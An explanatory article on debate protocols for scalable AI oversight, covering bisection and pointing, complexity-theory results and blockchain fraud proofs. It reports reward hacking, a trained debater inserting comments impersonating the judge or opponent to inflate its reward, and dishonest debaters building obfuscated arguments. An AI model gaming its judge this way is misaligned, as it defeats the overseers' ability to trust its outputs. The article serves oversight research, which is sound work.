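# Debate protocols that narrow a disputed reasoning chain to one checkable step

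## Why a judge would check only one step

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on work that a person cannot check in full. Two AI systems, the debaters, take opposite sides on a question, and a judge decides which of them wins. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and knows less or can read less than the debaters. Many versions of debate let the two sides argue freely. In the protocols covered here, the debaters must narrow their disagreement to a single small step of reasoning, and the judge rules only on that step.

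Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a limited overseer can supervise a more capable system. The obstacle is often the amount of material to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But a developer who paid experts to read a whole contract for each training example could not afford many examples.

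### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a person or another program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores the reasoning steps and rewards those a person endorses.

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research organisation Ought. In one of their examples, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although they had no record of similar telescopes. Some tasks leave little alternative to supervising the process, since nobody can wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast. When the outcome can be measured, a capable system may learn to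 raise the measure without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on mathematics problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People read solutions from a model built on GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, giving about 800,000 marks across 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model on those marks and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions to each of 500 test problems. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of them. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, but a controlled comparison with smaller models also favoured training on marks for each step. The researchers wrote that it was unknown whether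 the advantage extends beyond mathematics.

For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first bad step, since one mistake is enough to invalidate a derivation. They could therefore reject a solution by marking one step as wrong, but to find that step they had to read everything before it. In debate, an AI opponent does this search instead.

### Where the overseer stops following

In process supervision, overseers can reward only the steps they can endorse, and can responsibly endorse only the steps they can follow. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this limit the "human ceiling" in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*. As problems get harder, annotators struggle to tell a subtle error from a correct but novel step. A reward model trained on their labels may then penalise valid reasoning because the annotators couldn't follow it.

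The standard example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have rejected it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) picture a "spotlight" on the strategies that human experts can understand. Their training method keeps an AI system inside the spotlight, and they accept that the system will not learn excellent strategies that humans can't understand. Scalable oversight instead tries to widen the spotlight so that it covers more strategies.

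*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) raises a different difficulty, which is that judging one step can require a lot of context. Suppose an AI system is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. An auditor cannot tell whether this is a good idea without knowing a great deal about the design so far, and in the extreme case would have to redo much of the project. This difficulty could undermine any scheme that shows a judge only one step, including debate.

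An overseer can fail because there are too many steps to read or because a step is too hard to understand. Debate directly addresses the first problem. It helps with the second only to the extent that the debaters can break the hard step into smaller ones that each make sense on their own.

### A second AI to attack the chain

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe that some tasks are harder for people to supervise than others. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others on sight without being able to perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. For harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the person to notice even with an explanation. *AI safety via debate* proposes having a second AI system point out the flaw. The alleged flaw may itself be bogus or hard to assess, so the first system can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a statement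 that the human judge can assess.

Code review is a good running example, taken from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Alice, the first debater, has written a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program). Bob, the second debater, reviews it.

1. Bob claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
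2. Alice traces the function through on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
3. Bob picks out one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as Alice has described.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the production environment runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

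The judge can now look up which version is running. That takes little time and doesn't require understanding the whole pull request.

If Bob is wrong about the version, Alice wins, even though there may be a real bug somewhere else that nobody mentioned. The verdict on one step is evidence about the whole only if Bob chose his best line of attack. Irving and his co-authors accept this and compare debate to Go. A novice who cannot evaluate a single professional move can still count the score at the end, and the result of one game between strong players is some evidence about the moves that neither of them chose. For the same reason, a debater in their version of the game who abandons one argument for another concedes the first.

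Training is supposed to give the debaters the skill they need. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater gains whatever reward the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debaters improve by self-play, practising against copies of themselves, as the program AlphaZero did to reach superhuman strength at Go. An honest strategy is the conduct that the rules prescribe, in which Alice gives the correct answer and reports her steps faithfully, and Bob objects where a step is wrong. Calling a strategy honest doesn't imply anything about an AI system's character.

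The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that, if the claim holds, training will converge on debaters that tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. It is known to fail when a dishonest debater manages to build an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong although neither can find the wrong step.

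### The formal model

To prove anything about debate, theorists have to define the reasoning and what the judge does. They model the reasoning as a computation that follows agreed instructions, which may be in ordinary language. The transcript is a written record of the computation, with one entry per step. Many entries follow mechanically from earlier ones. Others need a person's opinion, which theorists model with a human-judgement oracle. An algorithm can submit a question to the oracle, which returns a yes or a no, but the algorithm cannot see how the answer was produced. Formally, the oracle is a function O from strings of bits to {0, 1}.

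Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate this with a review of the research on caffeine and learning. One instruction tells the AI system to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement, so each study requires a query to the oracle. They also let the oracle supply other outside information, such as search results and sensor readings. Looking up the library version in the code-review case would count as such a query.

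The debaters may also query the oracle, but each of their queries represents the AI system's own prediction of what a person would answer, based on its training. Only the judge's queries take up a real person's time. A protocol that limits the judge to a fixed number of queries therefore needs the same amount of human judgement for a transcript of a million steps as for one of a hundred.

The oracle is also the reason the theory uses two debaters. In an interactive proof, a single untrusted prover can convince a much weaker verifier of very hard mathematical facts by answering a series of questions. The main theorems behind that result require an exact mathematical definition of the task, and they fail once the computation consults a black box such as the oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recover efficient checking by making two provers compete.

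The model idealises people considerably. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct, so whatever a person decides about the last step counts as right. Zhang et al. build a different model in which the person can make mistakes.

Two properties define success. Take a claim that the answer to some question is yes, with Alice defending it and Bob disputing it.

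- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false and Bob is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them, and in the simplest protocols c is 1 and s is 0. In the code-review case, completeness means Alice can defend working code against every objection, and soundness means Bob can lead the judge to a real bug no matter how Alice describes her program. A protocol needs both, because a judge who rejected every pull request would satisfy soundness but never approve working code.

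Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe their debate protocols as "a type of process-based feedback", in which two AI systems compete to convince a limited judge that a result came from reasoning the judge would endorse. Ordinary process supervision requires a person to read and approve the steps, whereas debate requires only that the person would have approved them, given the time. Their theorems therefore require a transcript that humans could have checked through careful and perhaps very extensive analysis. If nobody can write out such an argument for a future result like Move 37, these protocols will not certify it.

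### How far a judge's reach can extend

Theorists measure the gain from debate with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. Four classes come up often in this literature, and each contains the ones listed before it.

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as testing whether a number is prime.
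- **NP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go.
- **NEXP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, such as whether three colours suffice for an exponentially large network that a short program describes, with no two linked points alike.

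The formula example also shows how a single AI system can help a weak judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the system just gives the judge values that satisfy the formula, and the judge checks them.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask what it can decide. Working alone, it can answer questions in P. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence, it can handle NP. If it judges a debate with polynomially many turns between perfect players, it can handle all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later extended this to NEXP through cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing the rest of the debate. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer theirs as an analogy. They do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE,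 but the analogy suggests that the judge's weakness need not be the limiting factor.

### Training signal or check at the time of use

Debate can be used to train an AI system or to check its output before someone relies on it. The original proposal uses it for training, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Alice would then submit her pull requests unopposed, and the user would rely on habits she learned while debating Bob.

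Large-scale training for mathematical reasoning already uses something close to this, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training with and without an opponent, using a language model as the judge. Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob. She was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and her rewards rose even as her accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy on held-out problems stayed at its peak. In the debate whose training the paper examines in detail, Bob was limited to 100 words, so the result is stronger evidence for having a critic than for narrowing a dispute to one step.

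Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would check output at the time of use by keeping the debate running without a human judge. The user would trust Alice's answer unless Bob points to a flaw. Zhang and colleagues instead consider a person who must decide whether to accept one answer from a finished model and who checks it personally.

The two uses call for different guarantees. A training signal can be wrong on a small fraction of questions and still make honesty the strategy that earns the highest reward, so a guarantee that holds on average over many questions may be enough. Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question separately. A company about to merge one pull request into its payment software has reason to want the stronger guarantee.

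## How a dispute is narrowed to one step

A debate protocol has to narrow a disagreement about a whole chain of reasoning to a disagreement about one step, whether the debate is used as a training signal or as a final check. It can do this by bisection or by pointing. In bisection, Alice states the chain's intermediate result at its midpoint, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. In pointing, Alice writes out every step and Bob names the one he says is wrong.

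Irving and colleagues illustrate bisection by counting prime numbers, and a small version of their example works for both procedures. Suppose the question is how many primes there are among the 1,024 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The chain takes the numbers in order, one per step, and adds 1 to a running count whenever a number is prime. Bob gives the correct total, 172. Alice says 173 because she counted 699 as a prime at step 700. The judge has time to test one number but not all 1,024.

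### Why some step must be in dispute

The state of the reasoning after each step is everything so far that later steps will use. Here the state is just the running count and the place reached. Alice and Bob agree on the starting state, a count of zero, but disagree on the final one.

Alice's and Bob's lists of states match at the start and differ at the end, so they have a first mismatch. In the step leading to it, the two debaters start from the same state and reach different ones. If the instructions allow only one correct result at each step, at least one debater has made a mistake there, and the judge can find out who by carrying out that step alone.

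Bisection finds a step of this kind without either debater writing out a full list. The proof concerns claims of the form "starting from state s, the next t steps lead to state s′". Suppose Alice has made such a claim and it is false. The rules oblige her to state a midpoint m, which splits her claim in two:

- the first t/2 steps lead from s to m;
- the remaining t/2 steps lead from m to s′.

If both halves were true, following them in order would lead from s to s′, and the original claim would be true. So at least one half is false, whatever m Alice chose. Bob works through the first half himself. If he arrives somewhere other than m, he disputes the first half, and if he arrives at m, he disputes the second. Either way, the debaters agree on the state where the disputed half begins and disagree on the state where it ends. This condition, the invariant, held at the start, and every round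 preserves it while halving the disputed stretch, so the process ends at a single step that begins from an agreed state and has a false result.

The proof allows Alice to choose each midpoint after hearing Bob's previous answer, which lets her move the error within the disputed stretch but not remove it. If her original claim is true and she reports the midpoints faithfully, both halves are true in every round, and Bob ends up disputing a correct step.

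### The 1,024-step chain, both ways

With bisection, the prime-counting dispute takes ten rounds.

| Round | Steps in dispute | Midpoint: after step | Alice's count | Bob's count | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | 97 | 97 | second |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | 136 | 135 | first |
| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | 115 | 115 | second |
| 4 | 641–768 | 704 | 127 | 126 | first |
| 5 | 641–704 | 672 | 121 | 121 | second |
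| 6 | 673–704 | 688 | 124 | 124 | second |
| 7 | 689–704 | 696 | 125 | 125 | second |
| 8 | 697–704 | 700 | 126 | 125 | first |
| 9 | 697–700 | 698 | 125 | 125 | second |
| 10 | 699–700 | 699 | 125 | 125 | second |

Only step 700 is left. The debaters agree that the count stood at 125 before it, and Alice says it rose to 126 because 699 is prime. The judge divides 699 by 3, gets 233, and rules against her. Doubling the length of the chain adds one round, so a chain of about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

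With pointing, Alice writes out all 1,024 entries before Bob says anything. Bob then sends the position of the entry he disputes, which takes ten bits because there are 1,024 positions. For entry 699, counting from 0, he sends 1010111011. The judge reads the count Alice claims at that entry and the inputs to the step (the previous count and the number 699), then does the same division.

Bob's answers in the table carry the same information. If we write 1 each time he disputes the second half and 0 each time he disputes the first, the column reads 1010111011. But Alice has to supply the whole chain in advance for pointing, whereas for bisection she supplies ten midpoints, one at a time.

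In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a judge must read when Bob does all the searching. They treat the reasoning as a circuit, a network of logical gates that each combine two bits into one. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits: the index of the gate Bob picks, the value Alice claims for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. With 1,024 gates, that makes 13 bits. Bob may also point to the final gate if its value doesn't match the answer Alice is defending, which stops her from writing out a correct computation of something else. The figure counts only the bits read, not the time a person would need to think about them.

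The same paper analyses a third route, which traces the argument backwards from its conclusion. If Alice says that an AND gate outputs 0, she must pick an input that she says is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, which Bob says outputs 1, he must pick an input that he says is 1. They continue until they reach one of the circuit's original inputs, which the judge can look up. The judge reads about one bit per level, so a broad, shallow argument requires few bits. For a chain of 1,024 gates that each feed the next, however, the bound is 1,025 bits, compared with 13 for pointing.

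Bisection gives the judge more work when states are large, which the prime example doesn't show because its states are only a couple of numbers. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's protocol, the judge checks that every midpoint is a well-formed state, so the judge's work grows with the size of a state times the number of rounds. With pointing, the judge reads only the entries that bear on the disputed step. Under either method, the judge puts at most one question to the human-judgement oracle. But pointing requires a chain short enough for Alice to write out, while bisection could in principle settle a dispute about a simulation with exponentially many steps, if the debaters had enough computing power to find its midpoints.

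*Debate is efficient with your time* calls pointing "cross-examination", but Barnes and Christiano use that term for a different procedure, which involves separate copies of a debater.

### When a machine checks the last step

Computer scientists were already using this procedure to settle disputes about ordinary programs. In refereed delegation of computation, described in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), a client with a weak computer pays several servers to run a program. The client is certain to get the correct answer as long as one server is honest, even without knowing which one. When two servers report different results, the client acts as referee. The servers help the client find the step where their computations diverge, and the client carries out that one step itself.

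A program's state includes the entire contents of the computer's memory, which is far too much to send in every round, so the servers send hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and the scheme uses a kind of hash where nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint. A server that has sent the hash of one state therefore cannot swap in another state later. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal paper on the scheme, describes a prototype called Quin that handled Windows programs, and reports that the protocol was practical in experiments on real cloud servers.

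Blockchain developers then adopted bisection with money at stake. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and some blockchains also run programs, known as smart contracts. On Ethereum, the best-known of these, every participating computer had to repeat every step of every contract. Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrum*, proposed running the programs elsewhere and using the blockchain only as a judge:

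1. One party posts the result of a computation, along with a deposit.
2. If nobody objects before a deadline, the result stands.
3. If someone objects, the challenger also puts down a deposit. The first party then splits the computation in half, and the challenger chooses a half to dispute.
4. They continue until one machine instruction is left. The first party must supply a short proof that this instruction was executed correctly, and the blockchain checks it.
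5. The loser forfeits its deposit, half of which goes to the winner. A party that misses a deadline loses.

If the party that posted a result wins the dispute, the blockchain still doesn't accept the result, and the party has to post it again. Otherwise a cheat could get a false result accepted by having an accomplice object first, dispute a correct instruction and lose on purpose. Alice's victory in a debate is likewise worthless if Bob wasn't trying to win. The deposits in Arbitrum and the zero-sum rewards in debate training are both meant to make opponents try to win.

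Arbitrum has since replaced its dispute protocol. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, in which each party commits at the start to the whole sequence of states by publishing a single hash that covers all of them. Alice fixes the entire chain in advance, as in pointing, so she can no longer adjust her midpoints to suit Bob's answers. The judge still sees only a few states, as in bisection.

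In a faster version of the older protocol, the defending party posted k − 1 evenly spaced states instead of one midpoint, which cut the disputed stretch by a factor of k in each round. The prime-counting dispute would take two rounds with k = 32 and one round with k = 1,024, at which point the procedure is the same as pointing.

BoLD went live on 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker could steal about $10 billion of assets with a successful false claim, and that an honest party needs at most about 60 transactions to defeat a challenge. Other systems of this type differ in how they handle many parties at once, but *Specular* (2022) observes that all of them rely on bisection followed by a proof of one step. The judge can be as simple as a 400-line interpreter, which is what Cannon, the dispute system of the Ethereum-based network Optimism,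 uses, according to *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022).

### Disputes over machine-learning computations

Researchers have recently adapted these games to AI models. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) consider a client who hires two companies to run the same training job and receives two different models. The companies keep hashes of their checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The referee compares the hashes to find the first training step at which the two runs diverge. Within that step, it finds the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, for which the same inputs gave different outputs. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

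Because hashes are short, Arun and colleagues have the companies send a batch of them in each round instead of halving the disputed range. With 20 checkpoints per round, the companies have to repeat less than 6% of the training to find the disputed step.

The harder problem is that two machines can run the same step correctly and get different answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a chip adds three numbers can change the last digits of the sum, and different chips use different orders. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that either machine made an error. Verde makes every machine use the same order. On one high-end chip, this made a small Llama model about 60% slower to run or train.

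The protocol in *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows results to differ slightly. It narrows a dispute to one operation, then checks whether the result lies within an acceptable margin of error. A cheat could therefore make many small changes, each within its margin, that together alter the final output. When Yao and colleagues tried to build such attacks, none succeeded against margins calibrated on real hardware, but up to 2.4% succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B against the much looser margins that follow from worst-case rounding theory.

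When rerunning the whole computation is practical, a dispute can be settled without narrowing it. In *EigenAI* (2026), a committee reruns the model from beginning to end after a challenge, and each member votes on whether its output matches the disputed one byte for byte. A judge who cannot read the whole chain cannot use this method. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the refereed model, in which the judge checks one step between two neighbouring states.

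All these systems settle whether a machine ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Debate, however, is supposed to catch false sentences, which a language model can produce even when it runs without error.

### Five premises behind the verdict

The argument for trusting a verdict on one step rests on five premises:

1. Alice can state the chain in steps.
2. If the conclusion is false, at least one step is false.
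3. An honest Bob can find that step.
4. The judge can evaluate the step on its own, from its stated inputs.
5. The judge rules on it correctly.

Together they imply that a false conclusion loses to an honest Bob, but a true one can also lose. Under pointing, Alice loses if she defends a true conclusion with a faulty step, so her defeat may show only that her argument was flawed. If Alice is honest and her chain is sound, Bob has no false step to name, but she still depends on the judge to recognise that a step is correct when Bob disputes it.

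Narrowing a dispute to one step requires the reasoning to be stated in steps. A program meets this requirement automatically, because a computer passes through a definite series of states as it runs. In ordinary reasoning, Alice has to produce the steps, and some good judgements may have no steps that people could check. Bisection is especially demanding because each midpoint has to include everything the later steps rely on. In a review of the research on caffeine and learning, the midpoint might have to contain every decision so far about which studies to include.

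*A false conclusion implies a false step.* For a program whose every step has one correct result, the invariant proves this. It also holds for a strict logical proof, because valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. Most reasoning in ordinary language uses steps that are only very likely to be right. If each of 1,024 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 36%. The conclusion could easily be false even though a judge would find every step reasonable.

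Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow human judgements to vary at random. In a computation of T steps, shifts of around 1/T in the probabilities of individual judgements can then add up to a large change in the result. They therefore assume a limit on how sensitive the result is to such shifts, and have Alice state a probability for each judgement so that Bob can challenge it. Yao and colleagues faced the same difficulty with rounding errors. The attacks they tried failed, which is reassuring about neural networks but isn't evidence about arguments.

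*Finding the false step.* Bob can check a program by running it himself, which takes about as much computing as Alice used. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD* documentation, anyone who knows the correct state can therefore challenge a false claim in time and win. But someone still has to do the checking, and Kalodner and colleagues describe a "Verifier's Dilemma" in which each party is tempted to leave it to the others because it takes work. In natural-language debate, even if Bob is willing to check, he may face an obfuscated argument and be unable to tell which half to dispute.

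A judge can check a machine instruction on its own because it reads only a few values from memory, and the hashes let the judge confirm that both parties had agreed on those values. In Verde, every operation comes with hashes of its inputs and outputs, so the referee can repeat it without looking at the rest of the model. A sentence in an argument doesn't come with a list of its inputs, and judging it may require far more context than the sentence contains, as with the email to the bolt supplier in Byrnes's example.

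A judge can rule correctly on a machine instruction because it has one right result, which a short program can compute. Rounding can allow more than one acceptable result. When the theoretical margins for rounding error cannot settle a dispute in TAO, a small committee votes on the last operation, so a correct ruling depends on most members being honest. If the last step calls for a human opinion, the judge may be mistaken or misled.

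Zhang and colleagues separate two ways a person's check of an AI system's answer can fail. In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a speaker called Lee has two overlapping sessions. The AI system cites the two schedule entries, and the organiser compares them with the source records. The check can fail because the cited entries are wrong or do not settle the question, or because the organiser misreads good entries. Zhang and colleagues give each failure its own probability, because better evidence makes the first less likely but does not by itself prevent the second. In a debate, the first failure would leave the judge with a step that cannot be judged from what is on the page, while the second would produce a wrong ruling on a step that could have been judged correctly.

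## What debate can decide with unlimited computing power

The oldest results about debate assume that an honest Bob can find a false step. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes. Under these assumptions, theorists can ask how hard a question can be before debate stops giving the right answer, and how much of the debate the judge must read.

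### From one argument to many rounds

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm H. It takes the question q and the debaters' statements, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The range of questions that debate can decide depends on how many statements the debaters make before H runs.

With no statements, the judge computes H(q) alone, which covers the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement x in favour of "yes", the judge can handle any question whose answer is yes exactly when

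∃x. H(q, x) = 1,

where ∃ means "there exists". These are the problems in NP, and x is the proof that Alice supplies. If Bob may reply with a statement y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1,

where ∀ means "for every". Alice now needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Complexity theorists call this class Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

In a debate about the best holiday destination, Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob may reply with any other place. If the judge can compare two places, Alice is sure to win only if nowhere is better than Alaska. Without Bob's reply, the judge would have to compare Alaska with everywhere else.

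Each further statement adds a quantifier (∃ or ∀) and moves the debate up one level. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues match these levels to ways of training AI systems. Supervised learning, in which people supply the answers, corresponds to P. Reinforcement learning corresponds to NP, and games between two systems correspond to the levels above.

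### A small formula played as a debate

The standard PSPACE problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Each variable in such a formula is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Here is a small one, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

∃x ∀y ∃z. (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z)

Alice claims that the formula is true. She chooses values for the ∃ variables and Bob chooses values for the ∀ variables, in the order the variables appear. The judge then puts the three values into the formula and checks the three clauses. Alice wins if all three clauses hold.

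| Alice's x | Bob's y | Alice's best z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Alice |
| 0 | 0 | neither works | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Alice |

The formula is true because Alice can open with x = 1 and then set z to the opposite of Bob's y. If she opens with x = 0, Bob can win, but only by choosing y = 0. If Alice had to choose z before hearing y, Bob could set y equal to z and break one of the last two clauses, so the formula ∃x ∃z ∀y with the same clauses is false.

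A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. A debate about it produces only one, so the judge reads 100 bits and evaluates the formula once.

Debates of polynomial length cannot decide anything beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by exploring the possible lines of play one at a time and storing only the current one. This may take exponential time, but it needs only about as much memory as one transcript.

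Conversely, bisection turns any computation with polynomial memory into a debate. A deterministic computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Alice and Bob therefore need only about m rounds to bisect any run that finishes, and every midpoint fits into m bits. With 1,000 bits of memory, 1,000 rounds can settle a dispute over a run of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

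The theorem requires each step to be deterministic. Irving and colleagues point out that if steps involve chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes. She could report 100 coin flips, all heads. No single flip would look suspicious, but the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, makes the theorem hold again, although Irving and colleagues doubt that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting game.

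### Earlier games with a judge

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published the link between games and PSPACE in 1981, in their work on alternating Turing machines. These are idealised computers whose choices alternate between ∃, where one successful branch is enough, and ∀, where every branch must succeed. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, credit them with showing that PSPACE corresponds to two-player games of polynomial length with no hidden information. Irving and colleagues took the underlying theorem from a textbook. Their contribution was to propose the game as a way to train AI systems.

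A judge who can hide information from the debaters can decide more problems. In a refereed game, the judge flips coins and exchanges private messages with two competing players. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian proved the main results in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)* (1997). They showed that one turn each, played at the same time, is enough for PSPACE, and that polynomially many turns are enough for EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. The extra power depends on secrecy, since *Class Description*, a reference entry on refereed games, lists the version with public coin flips as equal to PSPACE.

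### Questioning separate copies

Bisection requires Alice to write down the state at each midpoint, so the state must be small enough for the judge to read. If it isn't, she can only describe it loosely, and may reinterpret her description once she knows which half Bob disputes.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe running into this problem when people debated physics puzzles. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together if the opponent questioned the spill, but the ice alone if the opponent questioned the increase in displacement. Neither meaning supported the whole argument, but the opponent struggled to explain this within the character limit.

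The proposed remedy is cross-examination. When Alice makes a statement, Bob may question a copy of her as she was at that moment. The copy has seen nothing that happened later in the debate, and separate copies cannot communicate with each other. Bob can quote the answers to the judge. Alice therefore has to settle what she means before she knows which part of her argument Bob will attack.

In theory, this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The earlier example of a NEXP problem shows why. Suppose a short program describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour it so that no two linked points match. Nobody could write out her colouring during a debate, but Bob can still test it:

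1. Bob picks two linked points, u and v.
2. He asks one copy of Alice for the colour of u and another copy for the colour of v.
3. The judge runs the program to confirm that u and v are linked, and rules against Alice if the two colours match.

Each copy hears about only one point, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit the other copy's. The answers that the copies would give for all the points form a complete colouring, which Alice has in effect fixed in advance. If three colours are enough, she can use a valid colouring, and Bob cannot find an error. If they aren't, every colouring gives at least one pair of linked points the same colour, and a Bob with unlimited computing power can find such a pair. If the copies answer at random, he can put the same question to several of them and show the judge that they disagree. Any problem in NEXP can take the form of such a network, so the method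 works for all of them.

Barnes and colleagues apply the same idea to a long computation with enormous states. Bob asks copies of Alice for single bits of particular states, which commits her to every state at once even though the judge sees only a few bits. Bob also has to predict what her copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that the debaters are copies of the same model and that each knows everything the other knows.

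They also worry about how cross-examination would affect training. A dishonest debater would want to be unpredictable to its opponent but agree with its own copies, even though the opponent and the copies are all the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates cannot coordinate privately and lose if they make different moves. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training by self-play might never settle.

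### How few bits the judge can read

In the PSPACE result, the judge can read the entire debate. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied how much of it the judge needs to read. They define the Debate Query Complexity (DQC) of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the transcript, that a judge must read to decide it correctly under the best possible debate rules. The debate can be any length.

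Pointing gives an upper limit: if a circuit of s gates can solve the problem, its DQC is at most log₂(s) + 3.

A counting argument gives a lower limit on how many bits of the question the judge must read. Suppose that changing any one of the question's n bits could change the answer. The judge chooses each bit to read based on the bits already read, so there is one possible first bit, at most two possible second bits, at most four possible third bits, and so on. Across every way the debate could go, a judge who reads ℓ bits therefore has fewer than 2^ℓ different bits to choose from. All n bits must be among them, so ℓ must be greater than log₂(n).

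For some problems, the two limits are close. One example is deciding whether a string of 2²⁰ bits (about a million) contains an odd number of 1s. The answer depends on every bit of the string, so the judge must read at least 21 bits. A circuit with just under 2²⁰ gates, each outputting whether its two inputs differ, computes the answer, so 23 bits are enough.

Letting the judge choose which bits to read at random barely changes the lower limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits. For each position in the question, they take two inputs that differ only there and have different answers. They construct a transcript that could arise from either input, with Alice honest in one case and Bob honest in the other. Only the bit at that position distinguishes the two inputs, and a judge who reads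 too few bits will usually miss it.

Their main theorem identifies which problems need only a logarithmic amount of reading:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. The "/poly" means the judge also receives polynomially long advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content. The theorem needs the advice because the definition of DQC allows completely different rules for each question length.

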